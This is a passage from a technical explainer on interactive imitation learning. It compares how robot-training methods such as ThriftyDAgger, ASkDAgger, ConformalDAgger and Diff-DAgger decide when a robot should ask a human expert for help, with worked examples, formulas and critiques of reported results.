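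The steps the robot controls during gated training are not enough either, because the human takes over when the novice seems to be in trouble, so those runs don't show how the novice would have done alone. ThriftyDAgger therefore also has the novice run test episodes with no interventions. In the ring task, it ran ten after every 2,000 training steps. The 10,000 training steps that Hoque and colleagues report do not include these tests, which could add as many as 1,750 steps for every 2,000.

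The ThriftyDAgger experiments also included a physical surgical robot trained to route a cable around four pegs. It ran five test episodes of up to 100 steps for every 500 training steps, so testing could double its running time. Software kept the gripper at least a centimetre from the centre of each peg, which limited the damage a bad novice policy could do. A robot working near people would need similar protection, because the gate does not operate during these tests.

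Goal states are rare in the data because a successful run ends as soon as it reaches one. ThriftyDAgger therefore chooses training batches so that 10% of the transitions contain a goal state.

### The two switching rules

While the novice is in control, the robot asks for help if

$$\text{Novelty}(x_t)>\chi\quad\text{or}\quad\text{Risk}\bigl(x_t,\pi_{\text{nov}}(x_t)\bigr)>\rho_{\text{ask}}.$$

While the human is in control, the robot takes over again only if

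$$\lVert\pi_{\text{nov}}(x_t)-\pi_{\text{exp}}(x_t)\rVert^2<\tau\quad\text{and}\quad\text{Risk}\bigl(x_t,\pi_{\text{nov}}(x_t)\bigr)<\rho_{\text{return}}.$$

ThriftyDAgger uses a lower risk threshold for returning control, $\rho_{\text{return}}$, than for asking for help, $\rho_{\text{ask}}$. LazyDAgger has the same hysteresis. The discrepancy threshold $\tau$ and the novelty threshold $\chi$ are not directly comparable because they apply to different quantities.

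One rule uses "or" and the other uses "and", but both let the novice act only if the state is familiar and success is likely. The state must be familiar even when the estimated risk is low, because the Q-function is reliable only near its training data. In an unfamiliar state, it might predict certain success without evidence. In the ring task, removing either test reduced the trained novice's autonomous success rate from 73% to 49%.

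The rules measure familiarity differently because the human's action is available only during an intervention. The software then compares that action directly with the novice's, as in LazyDAgger. Hoque and colleagues consider this comparison a more precise sign of familiarity than agreement within the ensemble.

A novice that matches the human for one step may still fail the task. Just before the ring goes over the cylinder, both may propose moving straight down, but the novice may then tilt the ring and jam it. Hoque (2024), in *Scalable Lifelong Imitation Learning for Robot Fleets*, explains that the risk test keeps control from returning to the novice where precision may be necessary, while the discrepancy test keeps the system from relying on the risk estimate in unfamiliar regions.

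The novice's action can also match the human's by chance in an unfamiliar state, and the return rule does not check novelty. But the pseudocode applies the asking rule again at the next step, before the robot moves, so the human keeps control if the new state is still too novel.

### One episode, step by step

The values in this example are invented. Suppose $\chi=0.05$, $\rho_{\text{ask}}=0.6$, $\tau=0.02$ and $\rho_{\text{return}}=0.25$. The table shows selected steps from one attempt at the ring task.

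| Step | Situation | Novelty | Risk | Discrepancy | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The arm starts towards the ring | 0.01 | 0.20 | Unknown | Novice |
| 30 | The gripper has closed beside the ring | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.30 | Human |
| 42 | The gripper is around the ring | Not used | 0.35 | 0.01 | Human |
| 50 | The ring is off the table | Not used | 0.20 | 0.01 | Human, who then hands back |
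| 51 | The arm carries the ring | 0.01 | 0.20 | Unknown | Novice |
| 80 | The ring is tilted above the cylinder | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.04 | Human |
| 88 | The ring is level but off-centre | Not used | 0.15 | 0.03 | Human |
| 90 | The ring is in line with the cylinder | Not used | 0.10 | 0.01 | Human, who then hands back |
| 91 | The arm lowers the ring | 0.01 | 0.08 | Unknown | Novice |

At step 30, the missed grasp is unfamiliar, so novelty triggers a request even though the risk is below 0.6. By step 42 the novice agrees with the human, but the human keeps control because a risk of 0.35 is too high to hand it back. The same risk would not have triggered a request. The robot takes over after step 50.

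The tilted ring at step 80 is familiar, so a gate based on novelty alone would leave the novice in control. ThriftyDAgger makes its second request for help because the risk is 0.70. At step 88 the risk is low enough to return control to the novice, but the discrepancy is too high, so the human keeps control for two more steps.

The novice threads the ring at step 95. By then the human has taken 32 actions over two interventions, and the novice has taken 63. ThriftyDAgger adds the human's 32 actions to the novice's training data. The novice's 63 transitions help train only the Q-function, because nobody labelled them with a correct action. ThriftyDAgger then updates its thresholds, retrains the novice, and updates the Q-function to reflect the retrained novice's chances of success.

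### From a budget to thresholds

A user would struggle to choose a novelty threshold such as 0.05 without knowing how much the networks' outputs usually differ. With ThriftyDAgger, the user instead sets a budget $\alpha$, the share of time steps at which they are willing to be asked for help. ThriftyDAgger then sets each threshold for requesting help to the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of the corresponding measure over the states the novice has already visited.

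Suppose the novice has visited 1,000 states and $\alpha=0.01$. The software ranks the 1,000 novelty scores and puts $\chi$ just below the ten highest. It does the same with the risk scores to find $\rho_{\text{ask}}$. If the same ten states have the highest novelty and the highest risk, 1% of the states would trigger a request. If the two groups have no states in common, 20 states would, or 2%. The share of states that trigger a request can therefore approach $2\alpha$. A user could keep it within $\alpha$ by using $\alpha/2$ for each test, though the share might then be as low as $\alpha/2$.

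In the ring task, with a budget of $\alpha=0.01$, Hoque and colleagues report 1.15% novelty switches and 0.79% risk switches, which they describe as approximately within the budget. Each figure is close to 1%, but they total 1.94%, nearly twice the budget.

The total also depends on the denominator. The paper defines the budget as a share of time steps, while the instructions for the code, also by Hoque and colleagues, define it as the ratio of switches to the robot's own actions. Training included 84 interventions, which is 0.84% of the 10,000 steps but 1.44% of the robot's 5,847 actions. Neither figure matches 1.94%, possibly because some requests exceeded both thresholds and count twice in that total.

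Past states also predict future requests imperfectly because high scores tend to cluster. A novice that gets stuck for ten steps during a test episode may produce the ten highest risk scores. In a gated run, the first of those states would trigger a request and the human would take over, so ten states above the threshold would lead to only one interruption.

Quantiles make the gate less dependent on an accurate Q-function. Only the ranking of the risk scores affects who acts, so halving every score would not change who acts if the thresholds were recomputed. This supports Hoque and colleagues' argument that the Q-function can be less accurate than one used for reinforcement learning, because it only has to distinguish risky states from others.

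But a ranking doesn't measure how likely the robot is to fail. The risk test picks out about the riskiest 1% of past states, however good the novice is. A robot whose novice fails most of the time may therefore keep control in many other states where it will probably fail, and one whose novice nearly always succeeds will still request help. Cai and colleagues designed their gate to make fewer requests as the novice's actions come to match the human's. A ThriftyDAgger user would have to lower the budget to get the same effect. Hoque and colleagues suggest a lower budget at night, when fewer people are available, and a higher one during training than after deployment.

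### How long the human stays in control

ThriftyDAgger sets the thresholds for returning control independently of the budget. It sets $\tau$ to the novice's mean discrepancy in the states the human visited, measured after training, and $\rho_{\text{return}}$ to the median risk over the states the novice has visited. Brown's slides use medians for both. The mean is a looser standard than the median if a few discrepancies are very large.

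About half of the novice's past states have a risk above the median, so the human often has to guide the robot to a much safer state before the robot can take over again. A different quantile would make interventions longer or shorter.

Hoque and colleagues write that the risk test ensures a high probability of success before control returns to the robot, but this is doubtful early in training. In the ring task, a cloned novice trained on 45 demonstrations succeeded in only 24 of 100 attempts. Successful runs averaged 108 steps and failed runs lasted the full 175, so about 84% of the states it visited were in failed runs. An accurate Q-function would probably give the median state a high risk, and a state only slightly less risky would pass the test.

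The budget is meant to limit the supervisor's burden, which includes the time lost to switching and the actions the human performs, but it controls only the number of interventions. In the ring task, the human took 4,153 actions in 84 interventions, or about 49 each. With a 1% budget for requests, the human controlled the robot for 42% of the training steps.

Whether that is a problem depends on how long switching takes. If each action takes a second, 49 actions take less than a minute. Someone called away from demanding work may lose more time than that to the interruption, so limiting the number of requests is sensible. But if the human is already at the controls and switching there and back takes only as long as five actions, the interventions account for about 90% of the burden, and the budget does not limit their length.

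### What ThriftyDAgger needs that EnsembleDAgger does not

ThriftyDAgger spares the human from supplying an action at every step, but it has three requirements that EnsembleDAgger does not:

- a success signal that shows whether the robot has reached the goal
- test episodes in which the novice acts alone
- a learned value function, the Q-function, which needs updating as the novice changes

A simulator can provide the success signal automatically, but a physical robot may need extra sensors or a person to judge each run. The signal also requires a task with a definite end, such as threading a ring, rather than an ongoing one, such as staying safely in a motorway lane.

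ThriftyDAgger seems to need only modestly more computing than EnsembleDAgger. *Diff-DAgger* (2024) compares its own method with both gates on a task in which a robot pushes an object using camera images. Its method cut training time by a factor of 6.4 relative to ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 relative to EnsembleDAgger, which implies that ThriftyDAgger took about 25% longer to train than EnsembleDAgger. Choosing an action took nearly the same time with either gate.

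The more serious requirement is collecting failures, which Li and colleagues argue may be undesirable or infeasible when safety is critical. Their Reward-DAgger avoids the need for failures by using a general-purpose model of task progress that stays fixed throughout training.

They compared how well the gates detected failures in 150 runs on each of four simulated tasks. Reward-DAgger's best setting was the most accurate on every task, scoring at least 96% when successes and failures counted equally. They tested ThriftyDAgger with the ensemble and Q-function it had after three rounds of training. That Q-function estimates the novice's chance of success at that stage, so if an earlier version of the policy produced the test runs, the comparison may understate how well ThriftyDAgger works when its risk estimate is for the novice being run.

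## How should the thresholds be set?

The best way to set a gate's threshold depends on what the user wants to control. ThriftyDAgger's quantiles control roughly how often the robot asks for help. ASkDAgger controls the share of the robot's mistakes that the gate misses, and ConformalDAgger tracks how far the robot's predictions fall from the expert's actions. Only ASkDAgger targets failure directly, but it requires someone who can judge whether the robot's plans are right. A threshold chosen once before training is usually the weakest option, because its meaning changes each time the algorithm retrains the robot's policy.

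### Why a fixed threshold goes stale

Suppose a user picks a doubt threshold of 0.02 after watching the first novice, whose doubt exceeds it in 10% of states. Retraining on more labels brings the ensemble's outputs closer together, and the next novice's doubt exceeds the threshold in only 2% of the same states, so the gate calls the expert a fifth as often. The novice may have improved enough to justify some of that reduction, but the ensemble's disagreement can fall faster than its error.

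A discrepancy threshold keeps its meaning better across retraining because it is in the units of the action. A steering difference of 0.05 is the same before and after. But SafeDAgger has to predict the discrepancy, and a classifier trained on one novice's errors predicts the next novice's errors poorly, so SafeDAgger retrains the classifier in every iteration.

Retraining also changes where the robot goes. A novice that used to drop the cup may now carry it to the shelf, where the robot has little training data, so it can ask for help more often even though it has improved.

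Thresholds don't carry over well between tasks either. When Cai and colleagues ran EnsembleDAgger for comparison, they used a doubt threshold of 0.001 for driving and 0.005 for a maze. Recalibrating after each round can help, but it takes data. Li and colleagues left three methods out of their physical-robot comparison because calibration on 20 runs of the latest policy was highly unstable. With so few runs, a threshold intended to exceed 95% of scores depends on the one or two highest scores.

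### Learning the threshold from takeovers

EnsembleDAgger leaves the doubt threshold for the user to choose, but HG-DAgger's software estimates one by recording the novice's doubt each time the human driver takes over. If there are $M$ takeovers with doubts $d_1,\dots,d_M$, the threshold is the mean of the last quarter:

$$\chi=\frac{4}{M}\sum_{i>3M/4} d_i.$$

Kelly and colleagues discard the earlier entries because they come from novice policies that differ from the final one. Entries from only the last few takeovers would be even more relevant, but there would be too few of them.

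They tested the threshold on a simulated car that had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. They started the trained novice from two groups of states, one inside the permitted set (doubt at or below $\chi$) and one outside it. Both groups came from the same range of positions, with headings of up to 15 degrees either way and speeds of 4 to 5 metres per second, so that the second group would not consist of extremely dangerous states that a real drive would never reach.

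| Start | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Mean length of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the permitted set | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 seconds |
| Outside the permitted set | 7.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 seconds |

Collisions were 12 times less frequent for starts inside the set, and road departures 20 times less frequent. The threshold clearly separates better starts from worse ones, but the exact ratios are less certain. The collision and departure rates inside the set are identical to three digits, which suggests that both are based on the same small number of events. The range of starting positions was also 12 metres wide, twice the width of the road, so some runs may have begun off the road. Those starts would probably have high doubt, and the novice would already be in danger before it made a mistake.

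In another test, Kelly and colleagues mapped doubt over the area around the car for 40 random arrangements of obstacles to check whether low doubt matched free road and high doubt matched obstacles or the roadside. The learned threshold was close to the best possible on every measure they tried. Raising it by a fairly small factor marked dangerous areas as safe, while lowering it marked safe areas as dangerous. These results support the learned value, but they also show that the threshold can drift only a little before areas are misclassified.

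Neither test used the threshold to switch control, and Kelly and colleagues left automatic gating to future work. A gate that used this threshold would have several weaknesses.

The threshold is an average of recorded doubts, so many takeovers happened at doubts below it. If the last quarter of the log contains 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.10, the threshold is 0.05, and a gate that calls the driver only above that value would have called at just one of those four takeovers. The log also has no entries for times when the driver was content to let the novice drive, so we can't use it to estimate how many needless calls a threshold would cause.

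People also take over late. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models a human who steps in once the robot's errors over a recent window add up to more than a tolerance, although one large error can trigger an immediate takeover. If doubt rises as the car drifts further from familiar states, the doubt recorded at a late takeover is higher than the level at which the driver would have wanted a warning, so the resulting threshold is too permissive.

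### Tracking an error rate

In *ASkDAgger*, a robot that asks for help also shows the teacher what it plans to do. The teacher either approves the plan or rejects it and supplies a better one. Each answer shows whether the robot would have failed at that level of uncertainty, and the software can use this to set the threshold.

The user chooses one of three targets:

- Sensitivity is the share of the novice's wrong plans that lead to a request for help. A high target suits tasks where failures are expensive.
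- Specificity is the share of its correct plans that it carries out without asking. A high target suits tasks where interruptions are expensive.
- The system success rate is the share of actions that succeed, whoever chose them. The gate asks as little as it can while keeping this rate above a minimum, on the assumption that the teacher is always right.

The main difficulty is that the teacher judges only the plans the gate has flagged, so nobody knows how many of the others were wrong. ASkDAgger's gate, S-Aware Gating, therefore estimates the missing judgments. To track sensitivity, it repeats the following steps during training.

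1. Take a window of recent decisions long enough to contain a minimum number of known failures, 15 in the robot experiments.
2. Fit a straight line to uncertainty against the number of updates, and use it to shift old uncertainties to the level expected of the current novice. This deals directly with the staleness problem.
3. Fit a logistic curve that gives the probability of failure at each level of uncertainty.
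4. For each decision the teacher did not judge, draw "failure" or "success" at random with the probability the curve gives.
5. Find the threshold that would have produced the target sensitivity on the real and simulated answers together.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 several times and use the median threshold.

The robot also asks about a random share $p$ of its other plans, so that the curve in step 3 has some data at low uncertainty. These random requests catch some failures too, and step 5 allows for them. If the threshold alone catches a share $\sigma_\chi$ of failures, the total is

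$$\sigma=\sigma_\chi+p(1-\sigma_\chi).$$

With a target of 0.9 and $p=0.2$, the threshold has to catch 87.5% of failures. In a window with 40 failures, 35 would lie above the threshold. Random requests would catch one of the other five on average, bringing the total to 36, or 90%.

The most thorough test trained a network to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST data set, rather than to control a robot. The network processed 128 images at a time, then received labels for those whose predictions were uncertain, plus a random 10%. The test covered nine sensitivity targets between 0.1 and 0.9, with ten repetitions each. The table shows the sensitivity achieved for two of these targets, with and without the main corrections.

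| Target | Full method | Without estimating missing answers | Without shifting old uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.497 | 0.236 | 0.448 |
| 0.9 | 0.899 | 0.628 | 0.880 |

Estimating the missing answers matters most. Without these estimates, the software records failures mainly at high uncertainty, sets the threshold too high and misses more than a third of failures when the user set a target of a tenth. Old uncertainties did most of their harm early in training, when uncertainty was falling fast.

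However, based on the figures in the paper's appendix, the run with 90% sensitivity had a specificity of only about 0.55, so it triggered queries on about 45% of the images the network would have classified correctly. A gate can meet its sensitivity target exactly and still trigger far too many queries if its uncertainty measure separates failures from successes poorly.

Random requests made with probability $p$ keep sensitivity at or above $p$ and specificity at or below $1-p$. With 20% random requests, a target sensitivity of 0.1 produced an actual sensitivity of 0.2.

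The robot experiments used ASkDAgger to choose where a gripper should pick up and put down objects, given a camera image and a written command. In simulation, with a program acting as the teacher, the gate held its sensitivity near 0.9 across the tasks. A physical arm then learned from 150 demonstrations to insert coloured bolts into a model engine, and the gate's sensitivity again stayed close to its target. A four-legged Spot robot also used the method to sort waste.

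ASkDAgger also uses the teacher's answers as training data. An approved plan becomes a demonstration, so the teacher doesn't have to give one. A rejected plan can still be a good demonstration for a different command. If the robot was told to fetch the red bolt and planned to fetch the yellow one, the teacher can relabel the plan as a correct response to "fetch the yellow bolt". During retraining, the algorithm gives the most weight to recent plans that the robot was confident about but got wrong.

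In simulation, this required far fewer demonstrations from the teacher than the tested versions of SafeDAgger and ThriftyDAgger. Performance was at least as good on familiar objects and better on objects that had appeared in training only as distractors. In the engine task, the teacher took 3.7 seconds on average to approve a plan and 7.0 to give a demonstration. With the robot's movements, resetting and computation included, the totals were about 37 and 40 seconds, so approval saved the teacher's attention more than it saved time. If approving and relabelling take the teacher as much effort as demonstrating, ASkDAgger required more effort than the other methods on familiar objects.

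The approach suits robots that make a few large decisions, such as where to grasp. A robot that acts 30 times a second and asks its teacher to check a random 20% of its confident actions would interrupt the teacher about six times a second.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a list of past errors to set a margin that should contain the next error with a chosen probability. Suppose a robot predicts where the expert would move the gripper, and its last nine errors, sorted by size, were 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 8 millimetres. If the next error comes from the same process, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It therefore has at most a one-in-ten chance of being the largest, so a margin of 8 millimetres around the prediction should contain the expert's action at least 90% of the time. The method assumes only that every ordering of the errors is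 equally likely, so it works even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or the robot's model is inaccurate.

For a robot in training, the order does matter. One bad action leads to another, retraining changes the novice, and experts change their minds. Online conformal prediction drops the assumption and corrects the margin as answers arrive. If $q_t$ is the margin at step $t$ and $\alpha$ is the miss rate the user will accept, the update is

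$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\gamma(\text{err}_t-\alpha),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the margin and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the correction. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=1$ millimetre, each miss widens the margin by 0.9 and each hit narrows it by 0.1. The margin stays level when there are nine hits for every miss, which is a miss rate of 10%.

This method needs the expert's action at every step. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) extends it to experts who answer only sometimes. When an answer arrives, the update divides the correction to the margin by $p_t$, the probability that the expert answers, so rarer answers count for more. When no answer arrives, the margin stays the same. In ConformalDAgger, the robot asks for help when the margin exceeds a threshold.

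In an invented example, the expert volunteers an answer half the time, so each hit lowers the margin by 0.2 millimetres and each miss raises it by 1.8. When the margin exceeds 8 millimetres, the robot asks for help and the expert always answers, so a hit lowers the margin by only 0.1 millimetres and a miss raises it by only 0.9.

| Step | Margin | Robot's error | Does the expert answer? | New margin |
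|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 3 | Yes | 4.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 7 | No | 4.8 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 6 | Yes | 6.6 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 8 | Yes | 8.4 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 8 | Yes, because the robot asks | 8.3 |

Three more hits would bring the margin down to 8.0, and the robot would stop asking. The miss at step 2 has no effect because nobody observed it.

ConformalDAgger's margin depends only on earlier errors, not on the current camera image. It therefore rises only after the expert's answers have revealed mistakes, whereas doubt can rise as soon as the robot sees something unfamiliar. The margin also resets at the start of each episode.

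That makes ConformalDAgger good at detecting when an expert has changed strategy, which an ensemble trained on old data is unlikely to do. In simulation, a robot arm learned to carry a cup to one place, and in a later episode the expert began to prefer another. The expert's share of the steps then rose from about 20% to about 60% under ConformalDAgger but stayed near 30% under EnsembleDAgger. ConformalDAgger's miss rate peaked at 0.4 and settled at 0.2, while EnsembleDAgger's, with a margin of three standard deviations, peaked at 1.0 and settled at 0.4. The methods performed similarly when the expert did not change and when only the robot's starting position changed.

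Zhao and colleagues then tested a physical arm that wiped a line off a whiteboard with a sponge. A person first gave it 50 demonstrations of wiping in a straight line, then switched to a zigzag. ConformalDAgger triggered more requests for help after the switch, and the retrained robot wiped in a more distinct zigzag than the robots trained with SafeDAgger or EnsembleDAgger.

### What the coverage guarantee covers

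The guarantee is that the miss rate, averaged over a long enough run, approaches $\alpha$ however the data arise. With a constant correction $\gamma$ and errors no larger than $B$, the gap after $T$ steps is at most

$$\frac{B}{\gamma T}+\frac{1}{p_{\min}T},$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the lowest probability of an answer at any step. If $B=10$ millimetres, $\gamma=1$ and $p_{\min}=0.2$, the gap can be 0.15 after 100 steps, so a target of 10% allows a miss rate of 25%. After 10,000 steps it is 0.0015. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that robots usually run for a limited time, and their simulated tasks lasted at most 100 steps.

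The bound is stated as holding for every run, but it can hold only on average over the timing of the expert's answers. If the expert happens never to answer during a run, the margin never changes, no matter how many predictions miss.

The software also needs the probability that the supervisor will answer. Both experiments used a fixed 20% rate of unprompted answers. A real supervisor is more likely to step in when something looks wrong, and if the software does not account for this, it overestimates how often misses occur and makes the margin too wide.

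An average can also hide long runs of misses. Zhao and colleagues tested their update on Amazon's share price, with one true price in ten revealed. One version contained the true price 90.3% of the time, against a target of 90%, but its longest run of misses averaged 13 steps. A robot could crash during 13 bad predictions in a row. Even isolated misses may happen where errors matter most, so a calibrated gate can still miss disasters.

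Finally, the guarantee covers only the margin, so the user still has to decide how wide a margin justifies a request for help. Zhao and colleagues tuned this threshold by hand until the robot asked only occasionally in the first episodes. At half their chosen value, the robot asked for help 70–80% of the time before anything had changed. Over a fivefold range of thresholds, the miss rate was fairly stable, but the human's workload varied more.

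### Learning when to ask

AIM, the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism of Cai and colleagues, learns the gate itself. Its network, a proxy Q-function, scores actions from −1 (the expert's own) to +1 (too far from the expert's). In each state where the expert has acted, training reduces

$$\bigl(Q(s,a_{\text{exp}})+1\bigr)^2+f\,\bigl(Q(s,a_{\text{nov}})-1\bigr)^2,$$

where $f$ is 1 if the squared discrepancy exceeds a tolerance and 0 otherwise. The tolerance is the average squared discrepancy on the expert's data. A further term pulls each score towards 0.99 times the best score available at the next step, so a disagreement ten steps away can still raise the current score to about 0.9.

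A learned score still needs a threshold. With AIM, the robot requests help when the score exceeds the 95th percentile of scores over the states the novice has visited. AIM recomputes that value after each intervention, so the threshold falls along with the scores. If every score fell by the same amount, the robot would request help as often as before. Requests can still decline as the novice improves, because the stored states include some from when it was worse, and its current states score low by comparison.

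With AIM, the expert must watch and intervene during the first two runs, then acts only on request. Cai and colleagues compared the methods in MetaDrive, a driving simulator with heavy traffic, and in a MiniGrid maze where the robot has to open a series of doors. Each method could use up to 2,000 steps of the expert's time. The table shows how often the trained novices succeeded alone.

| Method | MetaDrive | MiniGrid |
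|---|---|---|
| Expert | 84% | 78% |
| AIM | 82% | 63% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 58% | 42% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 60% | 38% |

In MiniGrid, AIM needed about 400 expert actions, while the other two gates needed 2,000 each. In MetaDrive, the expert took 24% of all steps with AIM and 21% with ThriftyDAgger, so AIM's advantage there was that its novice learned more from about the same amount of help. These figures average the best checkpoint from each of five training runs, which makes every method look somewhat better than it is.

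Looking ahead seems to explain most of AIM's improvement. Without the term that spreads scores back to earlier states, AIM learned only to recognise disagreement, and its success rate in MetaDrive was 57%, no better than ThriftyDAgger's.

Cai and colleagues describe AIM as learning the human's own rule for intervening, but their experiments used neural networks as the experts instead of people. In the first two runs, these experts intervened whenever the discrepancy exceeded a tolerance, the same rule AIM's training assumes. The results show that AIM can learn to anticipate large discrepancies, but the experiments did not test whether people intervene by that rule.

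### Avoiding recalibration

Reward-DAgger, from October 2026, tries to remove the cause of stale thresholds. Its progress model, which also takes a written instruction, stays fixed while the novice changes, so Li and colleagues could choose one set of settings and keep it.

The gate tracks estimated progress on a scale from 0 to 1. It calls the human if progress has fallen almost steadily over the last 75 estimates and is at least 0.05 below its recent peak, or if progress has shown no upward trend over the last 225 estimates.

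Li and colleagues chose these values using four simulated tasks together. When they chose the values on a single task, the gate lost an average of 1.6 to 7.7 percentage points of accuracy on other tasks, depending on how they made the choice. When they chose the values on three tasks and tested them on a fourth, one version lost no accuracy on average but detected failures about 7% later than with values chosen for that task.

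Reward-DAgger then used the same settings to train robots on eight tasks, six of which had played no part in choosing them. Four were on a physical arm with a human expert. After two rounds of training, the arm succeeded alone in 51 of 80 attempts with Reward-DAgger, 42 with ThriftyDAgger and 44 with Diff-DAgger. A difference that small could be luck, but Reward-DAgger matched the others without being recalibrated. However, it reacts only after progress has stalled or reversed, which may be too late if the failure does damage.

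### What each method needs and controls

| Method | What the user supplies | What the threshold controls |
|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | A budget for requests and a success signal | Roughly, the request rate |
| HG-DAgger | A driver who watches constantly and reacts quickly | Similarity to the doubt at past takeovers |
| ASkDAgger | A target rate and a teacher who judges plans, some chosen at random | Missed failures, needless requests or overall success |
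| ConformalDAgger | An accepted miss rate, a limit on the margin and occasional unprompted answers | Recent prediction error |
| AIM | A percentile and an expert who supervises the first two runs | The rank of predicted disagreement among past states |
| Reward-DAgger | A written instruction and a general progress model, with settings tuned on several tasks | Falling or stalled progress |

The choice of target affects how many mistakes a gate misses and how many needless requests it makes. Suppose a novice makes 1,000 decisions, 200 of them wrong. A gate that triggers on exactly 5% of decisions makes 50 requests for help, so it misses at least 150 mistakes even if every request is justified. A gate with 90% sensitivity misses only 20 mistakes but may make several hundred requests. Later, when the novice makes only ten mistakes in 1,000 decisions, the 5% gate still makes 50 requests, at least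 40 of them needless, while the 90% sensitivity gate misses one mistake.

When failures are serious and a teacher can judge each plan, ASkDAgger's target is the most useful because it limits the failures the user is worried about. In fast, continuous control, nobody can judge every proposed action, so a limit on requests or a progress monitor is more practical. With either of these, the user should separately check how many failures the gate misses.

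Random checks are one way to do this, and they would work with any of these gates, but it takes many checks to show that mistakes are rare. If an expert reviews 50 randomly chosen decisions that the gate let through and finds no mistakes, the true mistake rate among such decisions could still be almost 6%, with 95% confidence.

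## How can doubt be measured when several actions are right?

The spread of a robot's proposed actions is a poor measure of doubt when several actions are right. A robot that has learned two good routes around an obstacle can propose actions as scattered as it would in an unfamiliar state. Newer methods instead test whether the chosen action resembles any that the expert took, or look for signs of trouble in the robot's observations and successive plans. They detect most failures in tests, but they often raise many false alarms, and an alarm may come too late for the expert to help.

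### Two routes round an obstacle

In designing EnsembleDAgger, Menda and colleagues assumed that the expert mostly does one thing in each state. Suppose instead that a robot is heading straight for an obstacle. Half the demonstrations pass it on the left, an action of −1, and half pass it on the right, an action of +1. Training on squared error pushes a network towards the single prediction $p$ that minimises

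$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+1)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}(p-1)^2=p^2+1,$$

which is $p=0$. Every network in the ensemble learns roughly the same answer, so doubt is close to zero and the robot drives into the obstacle.

EnsembleDAgger's discrepancy test would stop the robot, because 0 is far from both of the expert's actions. But the expert can only add more labels of −1 and +1, so the retrained networks still predict about 0, and the expert has to take over every time.

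ThriftyDAgger's bootstrapped samples would make the networks disagree, but only while data are scarce. If each network averaged 20 labels drawn this way, the variance of their predictions would be about 1/20, or 0.05. With 200 labels, this measure of doubt would fall to about 0.005, even though the novice would be just as wrong.

A policy that picks −1 half the time and +1 half the time would avoid the obstacle. Yet the variance of its actions is 1, the highest possible for actions between −1 and 1. A gate with a doubt threshold of 0.02 would call the expert every time, even though the robot doesn't need help.

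Discrepancy has the same problem. If the robot would go left and the expert would go right, the squared discrepancy is 4, although both routes are safe. LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger would then keep the expert in control unnecessarily. With *ASkDAgger*, the teacher can approve a plan that differs from their own choice, but someone has to judge each plan.

### Policies that sample their actions

Diffusion policies can represent several valid actions for the same situation, because the random noise they start from can lead to different ones. Flow-matching policies are similar, but follow a learned path from noise to action. Both usually produce an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. The robot executes the first part of the chunk, then plans again from its latest observations.

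Vision-language-action models (VLAs) build on networks already trained on large collections of images and text. Engineers add a component that outputs actions, often by diffusion or flow matching, and train the whole model on demonstrations of many tasks. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on detecting VLA failures, reports success rates as high as 80–90% on tasks from the training data, but 30–60% on new ones.

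Ensembles of these models are slow to update. On a simulated pushing task, updating an ensemble of five diffusion policies took about four hours per round, while updating a single policy with the gate from *Diff-DAgger* took 0.54 hours. The biggest difference was in setting the threshold, which took 48 times as long with the ensemble because all five policies had to generate actions for the entire training set.

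Sampling several actions from one VLA avoids the need for an ensemble but still takes extra time. In *SAFE*'s tests on one graphics card, generating ten samples instead of one took 1.5 times as long with the VLA $\pi_0$ and 2.2 times as long with its variant $\pi_0$-FAST. Sampling also brings back the problem of interpreting the spread of the actions.

### Does the action resemble a right one?

Diff-DAgger uses the loss from the diffusion policy's own training as its measure of doubt. During training, the algorithm adds noise to a demonstrated action, and the network learns to work out what was added. In the simplest version, the loss for an observation $o$ and action $a$ is

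$$\ell(o,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon,k}\,\Bigl\lVert \varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon\bigl(o,\ \sqrt{c_k}\,a+\sqrt{1-c_k}\,\varepsilon,\ k\bigr)\Bigr\rVert^2,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the added noise, $\hat\varepsilon$ is the network's estimate of it, and $c_k$ sets how much of the action remains at stage $k$.

While the robot runs, the software computes the same loss for the action the policy just proposed, averaged over 512 random draws of noise and stage. Left and right both occur in the demonstrations, so the network can remove noise from either and the loss is low. Far from the demonstrations, its noise estimates are less accurate and the loss rises. The gate calls the expert when the loss exceeds a high quantile of the losses on the training data, usually the 99th percentile. It usually requires two such readings in a row.

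In the most revealing test, a robot had to push a T-shaped object into position. In one condition, a single expert program gave all the demonstrations. In the other, two programs took turns, one preferring to rotate the object clockwise and the other anticlockwise. The researchers trained each policy until it succeeded about half the time, then recorded 100 runs without help. All three gates used diffusion policies.

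| Gate | One expert: failures flagged | One expert: successes flagged | Two experts: failures flagged | Two experts: successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-DAgger | 83% | 8% | 100% | 48% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 100% | 89% | 29% | 10% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 100% | 98% | 58% | 34% |

The ensemble gate flagged nearly everything with one expert but missed 71% of failures with two, the opposite error from the obstacle example. *Diff-DAgger* suggests that the conflicting demonstrations caused high variance throughout the training data. A threshold taken from that data would be too high for a real problem to exceed. The two-expert test set the threshold at the 90th percentile instead of the 99th, which should have made the ensemble gate call the human more often, but it also required two high readings in a row instead of one. The Diff-DAgger gate missed no failures with two experts, but it flagged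 almost half the successful runs.

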